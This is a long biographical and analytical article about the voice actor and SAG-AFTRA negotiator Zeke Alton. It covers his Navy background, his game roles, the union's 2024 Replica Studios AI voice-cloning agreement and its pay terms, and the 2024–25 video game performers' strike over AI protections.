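# Zeke Alton: video game performer and SAG-AFTRA negotiator

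## Navy service and acting career

Zeke Alton is an American actor and former US Navy test pilot who performs in video games, animation, film and television. He also volunteers as a contract negotiator for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Reporters writing about AI in games often quoted him in 2023 and 2024 because he could discuss both performing and the contract. Fortune's *Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (2024) reported that he had more than a dozen roles in the military action series Call of Duty and sat on the committee that was bargaining with the game companies. Crispin Freeman, a voice actor who interviewed Alton in 2024 for the podcast Voice Acting Mastery, also raised the subject because, as he said in *VAM 209*, Alton had extensive knowledge of the technology and of what companies were doing with it in their creative projects.

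SAG-AFTRA is the US union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other media performers, according to its *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*. It bargains for film and television under one contract and for video games under another, the Interactive Media Agreement (IMA), which sets performers' pay and conditions. The IMA covers voice actors, motion capture and stunt performers, singers, dancers, puppeteers and background performers. The new version then under negotiation would represent about 2,500 performers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video game voice actors say ‘soul of the industry is on trial’* (2023).

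For a voice part, an actor records lines at a microphone and the studio gives them to a character that artists have drawn or modelled. In performance capture, sensors and cameras record the actor's movement, and often face and voice as well, and the studio uses the recording to animate a digital character. Motion capture is the older term and usually means recording the body alone. Parvini (2024), in *Video game actor on strike doesn’t want his performances to be considered just data*, described the actor Noshir Dalal spending hours with sensors tacked onto his body while he performed overhead blows and aerial strikes.

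Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing recordings, images or text and produces new material from them. Companies can use it to make a digital replica, an AI-made version of a particular performer's voice or likeness that stands in for that performer. Fortune gave the example of Andy Magee, an actor who agreed to have his voice cloned. For each character, Magee recorded about 7,000 words, or several hours of audio, in every mood the character needed (happy, sad, under fire). A paying customer could then type almost any line and hear the clone speak it. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character or voice that is not meant to be any identifiable person. The difference matters for bargaining because a company can ask and pay the one known person behind a replica, while a synthetic performer may draw on many people's recordings and sound like none of them.

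### From test pilot to actor

Alton studied acting in elementary and high school, then gave it up for a while. According to Freeman, in *VAM 208*, he went through college on a Reserve Officers' Training Corps scholarship and did no acting there. After graduating, he served in the Navy for 20 years, first as a pilot and later as a test pilot. In GamesBeat's *Speaker Bio*, Alton describes the whole period as 20 years as a test pilot, which looks like shorthand, given Freeman's longer account. He also mentions being in Hawaii, northern Japan, Afghanistan and Somalia. According to his speaker biography for the voice-over conference VO Atlanta, he now uses his experience in military acquisition, the buying of equipment for the armed forces, to develop contracts for the union.

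Navy fliers who reach 20 years commonly stay on for promotion or retire to fly for an airline, but Alton went into acting. According to *Zeke Alton*, an entry in Peliplat's film database, he performed in theater and independent film while still on active duty, and studied at the Studio Theater Conservatory. By 2015 he was listening to Freeman's podcast for advice on voice acting. He moved to Los Angeles in 2019, after at least four years of preparation.

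Alton told Freeman that he approached acting as he would have approached any goal in the military, by studying, planning and training before he committed. He knew that starting late might put him at a disadvantage, and he tried to make up for it by being methodical. The host of another podcast, Making It To The Mic, also attributed some of his progress in voice-over to a test pilot's analytical mind, in the episode *S4E5*. Alton himself gives the most credit to a professional attitude. He accordingly advises beginners who want to make a living as actors to think of the job as a contribution to somebody's entertainment business.

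Alton is enthusiastic about acting as well as methodical. He told Freeman that he puts up with the mundane parts of the career to reach what some people call a flow state, in which everything but the character drops away. Both podcasts are friendly conversations with a man whose plan worked, so we can't learn from them how many equally methodical people failed. The plan worked quickly for Alton, who was voicing a character that Call of Duty players could buy within about two years of arriving in Los Angeles.

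### Roles in games

That character was Terrell Wolf, in *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War*. Wolf is an "operator", the series' word for a soldier players can choose to play as. The publisher, Activision, began selling him in March 2021 in a bundle of nine items, along with a shotgun design and a finishing move that involves a dog. Call of Duty's *Introducing Wolf* (2021) gives his date of birth and blood type (A+) and says he had a brother killed in Vietnam, but it does not name the actor who played him. Freeman credits Alton with the role, and with that of William Peck in the same game.

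Peck is a character in the Zombies mode, in which players fight the undead. BreezeWiki's fan-written page *William Peck* describes him as a former member of the US Department of Defense who defects to the East and becomes lead scientist of a research group there. He begins as an antagonist and returns in *Black Ops 6*, where Alton voiced him again on a map called Terminus, according to Dexerto's *Black Ops 6 Zombies voice actor confirms departure amid AI dispute*.

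Freeman lists three more of Alton's voice parts in large games: Quantum in *Ratchet and Clank: Rift Apart*, and Lendel Green and Mike Abadio in the space game *Starfield*. An anime database's page, *Zeke Alton*, spells Abadio as Ababio and adds *Diablo IV*, *Remnant II*, *Suicide Squad: Kill the Justice League* and *Spider-Man 2* to his credits without naming his parts. Anime News Network's *Zeke ALTON* lists him as Elder Faerie Cookie in *CookieRun: Kingdom*. His newer work includes Green Lantern in *DC: Dark Legion*, which he recorded under an interim agreement. Such agreements let companies hire union performers during the 2024–25 strike if they accepted the union's AI terms. VO Atlanta lists the game among his best-known credits.

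Alton played Elias Porter in the horror game *The Callisto Protocol*, released in December 2022. PCGamesN's *The Callisto Protocol cast and characters* lists him third, after Josh Duhamel and Karen Fukuhara. Wolf and Quantum were voice roles, but Porter seems to have used Alton's likeness as well. The developer, Striking Distance Studios, wanted its characters to look like the people playing them. Its chief creative officer, Chris Stone, told Inverse that the team used performance capture together with scans of the performers, and *Everything needs to feel real*, from the game's publisher, Krafton, describes long stretches in the motion capture studio to record every expression and move. Stone was talking about the cast in general, but Aftermath's *At SAG-AFTRA's First Picket* (2024) named this game as one to which Alton had "lent his likeness".

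### Animation, dubbing and screen work

Alton's longest job in animation is *The Boss Baby: Back in the Crib*. TVmaze lists him as Dez in 24 episodes released in 2022 and 2023, and as five other characters, including a delivery man and a criminal baby named Derek. Voice actors often play several characters in one show. In the first three episodes of *Devil May Cry*, released in April 2025, Alton plays Dr. Fisher throughout, as well as a soldier turned thief, a demon, and two men called Kurt and Chuck. TVmaze lists the last two as one character, "Kurt Chuck", but Anime News Network lists them separately. He played two guards in *ARK: The Animated Series* in 2024. The filmography in zoom.erl.ing's *Zeke Alton* lists him as Tafari in Marvel's *Eyes of Wakanda*, from 2025.

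He also dubs Japanese productions into English. Anime News Network credits him as the Chief in *Bullet/Bullet*, the Deputy Director in *Make My Day* and Naoko's father in *Thus Spoke Kishibe Rohan*. It also lists him in *Moonrise*, *Heavenly Delusion* and *Ghost in the Shell: SAC_2045*, without naming his characters. Two of his dubbing credits are for live-action films in the *Rurouni Kenshin* series.

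On screen the parts are mostly small. VO Atlanta names the police drama *S.W.A.T.* and *CSI*. Neither is in TVmaze's list, which has six other series, with one episode of each:

| Series | Part | Broadcast or release |
|---|---|---|
| *Grey's Anatomy* | Officer Almeida | May 2023 |
| *The Upshaws* | Police officer | August 2023 |
| *The Morning Show* | Concierge doctor | October 2023 |
| *Criminal Minds* | Don Bertoli | June 2024 |
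| *9-1-1: Lone Star* | Journalist | November 2024 |
| *The Sex Lives of College Girls* | Dr. Rosenfeld | December 2024 |

His film roles are similar, with a medic in *Missing* and a paramedic in *Afraid*. He also has named parts as Marlowe in *Knifeman* and Travis in *My Dead Friend Zoe*, which stars Sonequa Martin-Green and Morgan Freeman. *My Dead Friend Zoe* is the film that he, VO Atlanta and Crispin Freeman's podcast all mention.

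### What a game performance leaves behind

Alton appears on screen as Officer Almeida in *Grey's Anatomy*. In *Black Ops Cold War*, players instead see Wolf, a character made by artists, and hear recordings of Alton that the studio owns and can play in any order. In F Newsmagazine's *How Striking! Keeping the Humanity in Video Game Performances* (2024), Alton began his explanation of the worry about AI with this feature of the work: "Every job we do is for a digital avatar of some sort." He said it was therefore not hard to imagine employers training a system on the recordings and simulating the actors without hiring them again.

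Game performances already reach the studio as data, in roughly the form that a generative system needs. Magee had to record several hours of speech for his clone, but a studio that has made a long game with an actor holds many recordings of that actor in character. A substitution would also be hard to spot, because the audience sees a digital figure instead of the performer. Film actors' faces can now be scanned too, but most film actors are at least visible in the finished work. Audacy's *Video game actor says Hollywood strikes are ‘bellwether’ for AI protections* (2023) summarizes an interview in which Alton told the Los Angeles radio station KNX that AI had come into games sooner because games tend to lead television and film in making digital characters.

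This kind of reuse predates generative AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Erik Passoja voiced a Belgian geneticist in a Call of Duty game released in 2014. A friend's son, playing the multiplayer mode, then shot a different character with Passoja's face, armored and with shorter hair. Passoja called the reuse unethical but said his contract allowed it. The studio used a stored face that it had the right to reuse, without any machine learning. AI makes such reuse cheaper and more flexible.

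Other performers can't even point to a face. Brock Powell, who specializes in creature noises, told the same newspaper of hearing a distinctive "double roar" in games Powell had never worked on. Powell believed someone had made new sounds from old sessions and auditions, but conceded that proving who roared can be impossible. Movement performers may have it worst. Ray Rodriguez, the union's chief contracts officer, told Aftermath that players see only Spider-Man, even when a performer did the stunts behind his movement.

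A milder version of this happened to Alton, though no one has reported that AI was involved. When *Black Ops 6* added a Zombies map called Citadelle des Morts in late 2024, players noticed that Peck sounded different. Activision had made no announcement, but it acknowledged to Game Developer (2024) that it had recast several characters in the mode. Dexerto reported that a new actor appeared to have taken over the part. Alton said that, to the best of his knowledge, the performance wasn't his. He was bothered that the replacement wasn't credited. Fans had been writing to him because, with no other actor named, they could reasonably suppose he was still playing Peck.

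## Union roles and first public statements on AI

A performer's contract largely determines what a studio may do with their recordings, and Alton helps negotiate several of the union's contracts. By August 2023 he was on the committee bargaining over a new Interactive Media Agreement, the Los Angeles Times reported, in talks that had begun in October 2022. He was still a member, according to SAG-AFTRA's notice of the lecture, when he and the committee's chair, Sarah Elmaleh, spoke to a labor studies class at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 4 December, apparently in 2024.

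An episode of Making It To The Mic, apparently from autumn 2024, also puts him on the committees for television, film, commercials and animation. It is less clear when he joined each one. In August 2024, F Newsmagazine described him as the only person negotiating both the video game contract and the film and television contract. The overlap mattered because film and television settled their AI terms first, and Audacy had suggested in 2023 that such a settlement could serve as a model for games.

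Alton is not paid for these roles, because members of union committees are volunteers, according to SAG-AFTRA's *National Committee Service Request Form* (2025). His biography for VO Atlanta says his experience in military acquisition helps him develop and negotiate contracts. The biography gives no example, but buying aircraft for a navy also involves agreeing in writing on what the other side will deliver and on what terms.

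### How the union makes a contract

Alton explained the procedure in slides for a question-and-answer session with the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a professional association. According to NAVA's *Replica Studios AMA with Zeke Alton* (2024), a contract that covers many employers at once goes through seven steps:

1. The union holds "wages and working conditions" meetings, where members who work under the contract raise their problems.
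2. The union's president appoints a negotiating committee to represent different kinds of work and different parts of the country.
3. The committee sorts the issues, decides which matter most and turns them into a package of proposals.
4. The two sides bargain.
5. The committee approves the resulting deal.
6. The union's national board approves it.
7. The members vote on it in a referendum.

The video game committee has 13 members and the film and television committee has about 50, so Alton's vote should count for more in video game negotiations. Union members can still reject a deal that either committee negotiates.

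The television animation contracts went through the whole procedure in about three months. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 TV Animation Agreement W&W Meetings* announced member meetings for January 2024 and bargaining for February. The union's executive committee approved the deal at the end of February, and members had until 22 March to vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Referendum Booklet Television Animation Agreements 2023* (2024). They accepted it by 95.52% to 4.48%, SAG-AFTRA reported. The executive committee did the national board's job in step six. According to Alton's slides, it also does this for contracts with a single employer, because the board meets only once a quarter. The video game talks, by contrast, stayed at step four until 2025.

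AI can come up at the first step of contract negotiations. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 L.A. Local Commercials Contracts W&W Meeting* (2024) invited members to a three-hour online meeting solely about AI on 1 November 2024, five months before the commercials contracts expired.

### NAVA and its contract rider

These protections cover only people who work under a union contract. In the booklet on the animation deal, SAG-AFTRA told its members that much of the voiceover industry was non-union and had no AI protections. NAVA tries to help non-union actors too. It launched in November 2022, and in its first year it offered voice actors access to group health care and lobbied lawmakers about AI, according to Temple of Geek's *The National Association of Voice Actors First Annual Gala Raises Nearly $60,000* (2023).

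Accounts of Alton's position at NAVA differ. Freeman calls him a founding board member in *Interview with Zeke Alton, Part 2*. NAVA lists him on its administrative board, which supports its operations and committees, but the caption of a 2022 photograph on the same page puts him on the advisory board, as does Temple of Geek's *2nd Annual NAVA Foundation Gala Raises Over $70,000 to Support Voice Artists* (2024). NAVA calls its executive board the "first board", and his name isn't listed there, so "founding" probably means that he joined in the year NAVA began. He updated guests on the union's negotiations at NAVA's galas in December 2023 and December 2024.

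He also belongs to NAVA's AI team. NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices* lists 14 members, including Elmaleh and the creature-voice actor Brock Powell. The team wants a standard definition of synthetic voice work, baseline rates, and model clauses that actors can use before worse clauses become normal.

NAVA's advice depends on whether the actor has union support. It tells actors who find "digital double" or "machine learning" in a SAG-AFTRA contract to take the job and report the wording, because the union is removing such language retroactively. Non-union actors have to get it removed themselves, or through an agent or lawyer. NAVA suggests they talk to the client, who may not know the clause is there, since lawyers often add it "just in case".

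NAVA offers these actors a rider, a page of extra terms to attach to a contract. In the April 2026 version, *Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2026), the client agrees not to use a recording for any purpose that the original contract doesn't specify, and the ban expressly covers voice cloning and AI training. A second clause forbids the client from simulating the actor's voice or likeness. If the rider and the main contract conflict, the rider takes precedence. NAVA also offers an earlier version, *Synthetic Voice/Artificial Intelligence Rider* (2025), free in English and Spanish, with a warning that it isn't legal advice.

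Temple of Geek reported that actors had used the rider on hundreds of jobs by the end of 2024. But the rider has no effect unless the client signs it, and a beginner without an agent is in a weak position to insist on that. Child voice actors also face AI clauses in their contracts. *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* (Knapp, 2026) reports that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter condemning those clauses.

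### The interviews of summer 2023

In its #fAIrVoices campaign in May 2023, NAVA called for performers' active consent, explicit limits on use, appropriate payment, and tracking of each recording and everything made from it (NAVA, 2023). Alton made much the same case to a wider public that summer, while film and television actors were on strike, partly over AI. The strike didn't cover games, which had a separate contract from 2017 with no terms on AI.

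Alton spoke to the radio station KNX after the chip company Nvidia demonstrated a game character that could hold an unscripted conversation with a player. Audacy judged the voice robotic and the dialogue clumsy, but the demonstration alarmed writers and developers as well as actors. Alton said that AI had come into games sooner. He called the Hollywood strikes a "bellwether" for entertainment and beyond, and the first public battle over AI displacing jobs. He said part of the struggle was to persuade executives and accountants that return on investment isn't everything in art.

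Alton's point about games is about timing. If games get a technology first, game actors face its problems first, but they won't necessarily lose their jobs. To argue that they would, Alton also had to say which jobs AI would take, and he did so to the Los Angeles Times in August.

His claim was about nonplayer characters, the figures in a game that no player controls, such as shopkeepers or guards. A large game needs many of them, and most have little to say. According to Alton, most actors "cut their teeth" on these roles and learn to carry a leading part. Without regulation, he said, AI voices would take them over. Actors would then lose the fees for small parts, and future leads would have nowhere to learn the work.

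He added that a good union contract wouldn't remove the danger, since companies could hire non-union actors instead. He said companies were already feeding recordings of non-union characters into machine learning systems and would later use those systems to voice characters without hiring anyone. He warned that a newcomer might soon find that "your very first job is your last job," because the recordings from that job would supply the material for a replacement.

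He supported this by saying that "you see it across social media all the time", which is thin evidence. F Newsmagazine describes one such post from the same month. The voice actor Kyle McCarley had found a job advertisement from HoYoverse, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, for a researcher to work on generative speech models and audio datasets. McCarley told colleagues that the company was using their work to train AI. The advertisement shows that HoYoverse wanted to build such models, but not whose recordings it would use.

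The newspaper's opening example was Erik Passoja, whose face was reused on another character in a 2014 Call of Duty game. Passoja's contract allowed this, so his case illustrates why Alton wanted new contract terms, though it involved neither AI nor a beginner. Passoja also wanted digital watermarks on a performer's face, voice and movement, so that companies could track each use and pay for it. Tim Friedlander, NAVA's president, described an actor who had found her voice from an old game in a new mobile game. Friedlander couldn't tell whether someone had copied the recording or cloned the voice.

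Alton asked for a baseline agreement requiring companies to get consent to use a performer's work, pay for the use, and be open about any data they use for training. He said that actors and writers weren't asking for an end to AI, and he told Fortune in February 2024 that he was "not interested so much in banning AI". He was open to tools that would spare actors the most punishing work, such as battle shouts and performing falls and deaths for motion capture. Some union members did want an end to AI, and SAG-AFTRA's animation negotiators responded in March 2024 by comparing them to vaudeville performers who refused to appear in silent films.

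These demands don't quite address his worry about beginners. Consent and payment help actors whose recordings a company wants to use, but someone who has never had a part has no recordings to withhold. A studio could license one willing actor's voice for fifty guards, or use a synthetic voice that resembles nobody, and treat everyone whose recordings it used fairly while still hiring no newcomers. To protect the small parts themselves, a contract needs some rule about replacing people. The animation deal has a weak one, which requires producers to notify the union and bargain whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of a voice actor.

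### Minor parts since the forecast

The market research firm Newzoo predicted in 2023 that developers would use AI voices to save time and money, Parvini reported. Newzoo said voice actors might have fewer opportunities as a result, which Alton also expected. It also pointed out that prestige games such as *The Last of Us* use performers much as Hollywood does. This is compatible with Alton's expectation that AI will replace performers in small parts before large ones.

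The clearest damage reported in 2025 was to soundalikes, who imitate a famous actor when a studio can't get the original. Aftermath's *It's Just Not Impressive If A Robot Is Doing It* found that AI was hurting them especially badly, even after the union won its new video game contract that June. Square Enix and Disney, for example, couldn't get Tom Hanks for one of their games. AI competes directly with soundalikes' skill at reproducing an existing voice. Because soundalikes are specialists, the finding supports Alton's general fear of replacement more than his forecast about beginners.

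Developers are also giving minor characters to AI, as he expected. Cizek's *We're Not Making Twins* describes *Block Party*, a game in development that fills a version of Brooklyn with AI-powered characters modelled on its makers' neighbors. It's hard to say how many actors such a game puts out of work, because a small studio might never have hired a cast for all those neighbors. Alton made a similar point to Fortune when he asked how a studio could populate thousands of planets and pay an actor for every inhabitant. "That just becomes unreasonable at a point," he said. AI voices take away beginners' jobs only when they fill parts that a studio would otherwise have paid actors to play.

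Alton was right about where developers would use AI, but these cases don't show that newcomers can no longer get into the profession. Finding out would require counting the small parts that studios cast each year and how many went to newcomers.

Some people in the industry expected the opposite. Bobby Kotick, then chief executive of Activision Blizzard, said in October 2023 that better graphics would raise players' expectations so much that studios would need more writers and actors, according to F Newsmagazine. Strauss Zelnick of Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, said that AI would make jobs easier and more efficient but that hits would still come from human genius. Andrew Wilson of Electronic Arts hoped to build bigger games faster. Respeecher, a company that used AI to re-create a dead actor's voice for an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077*, told Axios that the technology works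 best for modifying human voices.

All four had a commercial interest in saying so, though they could still be right. Of these forecasts, only Kotick's is for more acting work, and both his and Alton's could come true. Studios might hire more actors for long, demanding parts and fewer for guards and shopkeepers. Established actors would benefit, and it would be years before studios ran short of trained leads, as Alton feared they would.

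Andy Magee's experience is a better objection to the line about the first job being the last. Magee, who had worked as a delivery driver and a farmer, told Fortune that AI voice work was his break into the industry. Replica Studios found him through a clip of his Scottish accent and paid him to record voices for cloning. That work led to parts that didn't involve AI, including one in the strategy game *Godsworn*. But he is only one actor, and he knew from the start that the company would clone his voice, while the newcomers Alton had in mind thought they were recording an ordinary part.

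## The Replica Studios voice agreement of January 2024

Replica Studios, the company that cloned Magee's voice, was an Australian startup whose software turned text into speech for games and other media. On 9 January 2024, at the CES technology show in Las Vegas, Replica and SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement that let union members have their voices cloned and license the clones to game developers. Replica's chief executive, Shreyas Nivas, said the two had been talking for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Actors can start selling AI voice clones to game companies* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, called the deal "a great example of AI being done right" in the union's announcement. Many voice actors first heard of it that day, and some of the best known objected publicly.

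Alton took questions about the deal from voice actors at a NAVA session on 15 January. He sat on the union's interactive negotiating committee, which had done the bargaining, according to GameSpot's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members* (2024).

The agreement covered only Replica. Sarah Elmaleh, the committee's chair, explained in Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg* that a performer would sign with Replica, which would have to pass the same protections on to any developer licensing the voice. Developers who wanted to clone actors' voices themselves would need terms under the IMA, and the union was still negotiating those.

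The agreement had two parts, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *SAG-AFTRA Signs Agreement for Use of AI Voices in Internal Development* (2024). The development part governed how Replica made a voice replica and used it internally, for instance in demonstrations. The licensing part governed what Replica and its clients could do with the replica in a game. Clients could use replicas for leading characters and background chatter, but only to speak scripted lines. Unscripted characters like the one Nvidia had demonstrated would have needed a separate negotiation.

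### Consent and disclosure

Alton's slides, which NAVA published, describe the agreement's terms. A performer's consent to developing a voice model lasted one year. Consent to using their recordings in a foundation model, a general voice model from which a company can build particular voices, lasted three years. For games, the performer consented to each project separately, and Replica had to ask again if the information about a project changed.

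Replica also needed the performer's consent to clone a voice from existing recordings. If the performer died, the right to consent passed to the estate. GameSpot, which had the full contract by the day after the announcement, reported the same requirement.

Before asking for consent, Replica owed the performer a "full and forthright description" of the intended use. Alton's slides list what that included:

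- the game's name or code name, its genre, and whether it was based on an existing film, book or other work;
- the size of the role, with the expected number of lines if known, and whether the performer had played the role before;
- whether the replica would deliver profanity, sexual scenes, or religious, political or otherwise controversial material;
- whether the project had commercial sponsors or would use the replica in advertisements;
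- the character's gender, race and ethnicity, and whether the player or the system could change the character's appearance.

An actor in a recording booth can see the lines and refuse to read them, but an actor whose replica is used has only this description to go on, so it matters a great deal how complete it is. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, called the agreement "a little light" on what "informed" consent meant in its commentary *Whose voice is it anyway*. The list addresses much of that complaint, although people will disagree about what "a reasonable person" would consider controversial. According to GameSpot, performers could also refuse to let their replicas be used for such material.

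Replica was responsible for its clients' compliance. In a dispute, it had to give the union the information needed to check whether a client had complied, which amounted to a right to audit. It also had to report data breaches. A game's credits had to disclose the use of AI voice replicas, though the slides include no requirement to name the actors whose voices were replicated.

The agreement was weaker on tracking, with Replica promising only "commercially reasonable best efforts" to develop a way to track each replica's use during the agreement. Gaps in tracking could affect pay, because a performer's fee for a released game depended on how many lines the replica spoke. Alton's slides list watermarks and other tracking systems among the technologies companies were still exploring.

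### What a replica earned

The agreement tied pay to scale, the minimum fee that the IMA sets for a session. A secondary payment is an extra sum under the IMA that depends on how many sessions a performer works on a game. The slides give these minimums:

| Use | Minimum pay |
|---|---|
| Four-hour session to record material for a replica | Scale |
| Six-hour session | Twice scale |
| Building a replica from existing recordings | Scale |
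| Unlimited placeholder dialogue in pre-production, for two years | Twice scale |
| One more year of placeholder dialogue | Scale |
| Released game, first 300 lines or 3,000 words | Scale plus the first secondary payment |
| Each further 300 lines or 3,000 words | Scale |

A developer needed a license to put the voice in a game, because the recording fee didn't cover that use. Each license counted as a new union project with its own payments.

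If a replica spoke 900 lines in a released game, averaging no more than ten words each, the performer would earn scale and the first secondary payment for the first 300 lines, then scale twice more for the other 600. At an illustrative scale of $1,000, the total would be $3,000 plus the first secondary payment. The IMA's rules on multi-session payments also applied, so the performer could earn more for the later lines. Longer lines might also raise the fee, since 900 lines of 15 words make 13,500 words, or four and a half blocks of 3,000. GameSpot reported that grunts and monster noises counted as words.

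Nivas told reporters that *Red Dead Redemption 2* had 500,000 lines of recorded dialogue and suggested that automated voices could make such work cheaper. At the agreement's minimum rates, using replicas for that many lines would require at least 1,667 scale payments, or about $1.7 million using the same round figure for scale. Whether that is cheaper than hiring live actors depends on how many lines they record in a session and how much a studio saves by not booking and directing them.

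The savings are easier to see with small parts. Fifty guards with six lines each have 300 lines in total. On the slides' figures, one replica could voice them all for one payment of scale plus the first secondary payment, whereas a studio using live actors might well have hired several.

Alton had worried about these beginners' parts five months earlier. Nathan Grayson raised the same objection in Aftermath, asking where lesser-known actors would "cut their teeth" if AI supplied the background chatter. Alton's slides list no limit on how many actors one replica could replace.

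### The dispute over approval

The announcement described the contract as "approved by affected members of the union's voiceover performer community". Steve Blum, who voiced Grunt in *Mass Effect 2*, replied that as far as he knew, nobody in that community had approved it. PC Gamer's *Actors' union SAG-AFTRA announces 'ethical AI' agreement with Replica* named seven other prominent performers and directors who had responded similarly, and described the list as abridged. One of them, Elias Toufexis of *Deus Ex* and *Starfield*, said no one had asked for his opinion, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Video game actors speak out after union announces AI voice deal*. Erika Ishii of *Apex Legends* asked whether any of the members who approved it was a working voice actor.

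At least two committee members were game performers, since Elmaleh had played the Cube Queen in *Fortnite* and Alton had roles in Call of Duty. Some of the other anger arose because actors at first mistakenly thought the union had settled AI terms with the whole games industry. They had authorized a strike over the industry's contract a few months before. The union's wording did little to prevent the misunderstanding.

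Allegra Clark, who has voiced characters in *Apex Legends* and *Genshin Impact*, objected, regardless of the mistake, that the leadership had approved the deal during the industry-wide negotiations without letting members vote on their own future.

The union published the full contract, a summary and answers to common questions the next day, and held a town hall that reassured some of the actors. The union explained that its interactive committee had negotiated the deal and that its constitution let the executive committee approve a contract with a single company without a members' vote.

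Alton's slides describe the same procedure. For a single employer, staff negotiate based on existing agreements, and then the national board or the executive committee approves the result. The seven-step process for industry-wide contracts, which includes a referendum, doesn't apply. He added that member involvement varies, and that the interactive committee pushes to negotiate and approve each such deal itself.

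The union seems to have meant that performers on its committee had approved the agreement on behalf of the others, while Blum and Toufexis were talking about whether anyone had consulted the people who do the work. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, added to the confusion by saying that the deal built on "the terms approved by 80% of our members just a month ago". He evidently meant the film and television contract, which also required consent and payment for digital replicas. Members had approved those principles in that contract without voting on the Replica agreement itself.

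The union was right that its rules didn't require a vote, but it overstated its case if it said, as Aftermath reported, that it never holds union-wide votes on single-employer agreements. Alton's slides describe a contract with Netflix that had a committee of appointed members and went to a full referendum. The union could presumably have done the same with Replica. But a vote of the whole membership would have answered Clark's complaint better than Toufexis's, because most of the union's members don't voice games. Consulting more game actors before the announcement would have been closer to what Toufexis wanted.

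### Objections to the deal itself

Other critics were more concerned about whether consent would protect performers than about how the union had approved the agreement. Performers had to opt in, but Caroline Kwan, an actor and union member, told Aftermath that most actors lack the leverage to refuse when an employer wants to replicate them, because they fear losing that job and later ones. The agreement's disclosures don't remove that pressure, since an actor can know exactly what a replica will be used for and still feel unable to refuse.

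The union replied that the alternative was worse, because foreign and non-union companies were already setting terms, some of them highly exploitative. Crabtree-Ireland told the audience at CES that AI "is not something we can block". Tara Strong, who has voiced many cartoon and game characters, said she was already sending cease-and-desist letters to websites offering copies of her voice. A contract with Replica couldn't bind those websites, so Friedlander, of NAVA, wanted legislation. Alton's slides covered both the agreement and bills in Congress, California and Tennessee.

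Alton supported the deal, but Fortune reported in February 2024 that he hadn't yet agreed to lend his own voice to an AI replica. Elmaleh, who said she had once been one of the more conservative voices on AI, told the magazine that developers should be able to offer such work and actors should be able to consider it.

### Alton's defence on the picket line

By August 2024 the union was on strike against the large game companies, mainly over AI. At a picket outside WB Games in Burbank on 1 August, Alton told Aftermath that Replica had given performers "consent, control, and compensation" for both digital replicas and synthetic performers. He said it was therefore unreasonable for a few companies to try to gather all the rights they would need to replace actors completely. Torian Brackett, a voice actor who had criticized the quality of Replica's voices in January, also thought the deal looked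 like a good template.

The agreement showed that an AI company would accept the union's terms on replicas, but it is weaker evidence of what a game publisher could reasonably accept. Replica sold licensed voices, which Nivas contrasted with those of companies that scraped recordings without permission, so the union's endorsement helped him sell them. A publisher making replicas for its own games would take on the same obligations without that benefit.

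The terms in Alton's slides support his claim about synthetic performers on consent but not on compensation. According to Loeb & Loeb, the agreement defined a digital voice replica as a model trained on the recordings of specific people and having identifiable characteristics of its own. That doesn't describe a synthetic voice meant to resemble nobody. The closest provision was the three-year consent for foundation models, which gave performers some control over whether their recordings went into a system that might produce such voices. But the slides list no payment for a character voiced by the foundation model itself.

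A later union agreement with Ethovox, a company founded by the game voice actor Cissy Jones, dealt with that kind of payment more directly. The company agreed to pay members who helped build its foundation model session fees and a share of revenue for as long as the model lasted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Deal on AI Protections With Digital Replica Company Ethovox*. SAG-AFTRA also announced a deal with Narrativ, an online marketplace for AI-made audio advertisements, in *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*. Crabtree-Ireland had said in January that he hoped more companies would follow Replica.

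### The end of Replica

The union had called the agreement experimental and limited it to one year, so it would have expired around January 2025. It is unclear whether the two sides renewed it. Replica shut down its service on 30 June 2025 because it had failed to become profitable or raise enough money in a crowded market, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025). Independent studios had adopted its tools, but it was competing with much larger businesses such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The article does not blame the union's terms. Still, Alton's example shows only that a company would sign those terms, not that it could make money under them.

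Replica was looking for a buyer when it announced its closure, which raised the question of what a new owner could do with the cloned voices. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* addresses this for a different contract, which covers lower-budget independent games. It tells performers that a buyer takes on the obligations along with the assets and must get their consent for any future use. Replica's agreement also required consent for each game, so the same reasoning should apply. Enforcing it could be harder, because the company responsible for its clients' compliance had closed.

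## The video game strike and the 2025 contract

Replica had accepted the union's terms for digital replicas in early 2024, but the large game companies had not. Talks on a new IMA had started in October 2022, a month before the old contract was due to expire, and members authorized a strike in September 2023. The strike began on 26 July 2024. Ten companies bargained as a group, including Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and WB Games. F Newsmagazine reported that the strike also covered any other company that hired union performers for games, unless it signed an interim agreement. The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025, two days after reaching a tentative deal. Members ratified the contract on 9 July by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025).

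### Who counted as a performer

When the strike began, the companies' spokesperson, Audrey Cooling, said the two sides had already agreed on 24 of 25 proposals. She said the companies' offer required consent and fair pay for "all performers working under the IMA", according to LAist's *Video game performers strike over AI*. Sarah Elmaleh, who chaired the union's committee, answered that the companies didn't regard people who act out movements as performers. If Elmaleh was right, Cooling's statement could be true by the companies' definition of "performers" even if the offer excluded someone whose job was to run, slip and fall like a soldier.

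Andi Norris, another committee member, plays aliens and zombies in a suit covered with sensors. Norris told NPR's Mandalit del Barco, in *After more than a year of negotiations, SAG-AFTRA video game performers are on strike*, that the companies considered some movement performances "just data". Norris said the companies would argue that crawling over the floor and walls as a creature wasn't a performance.

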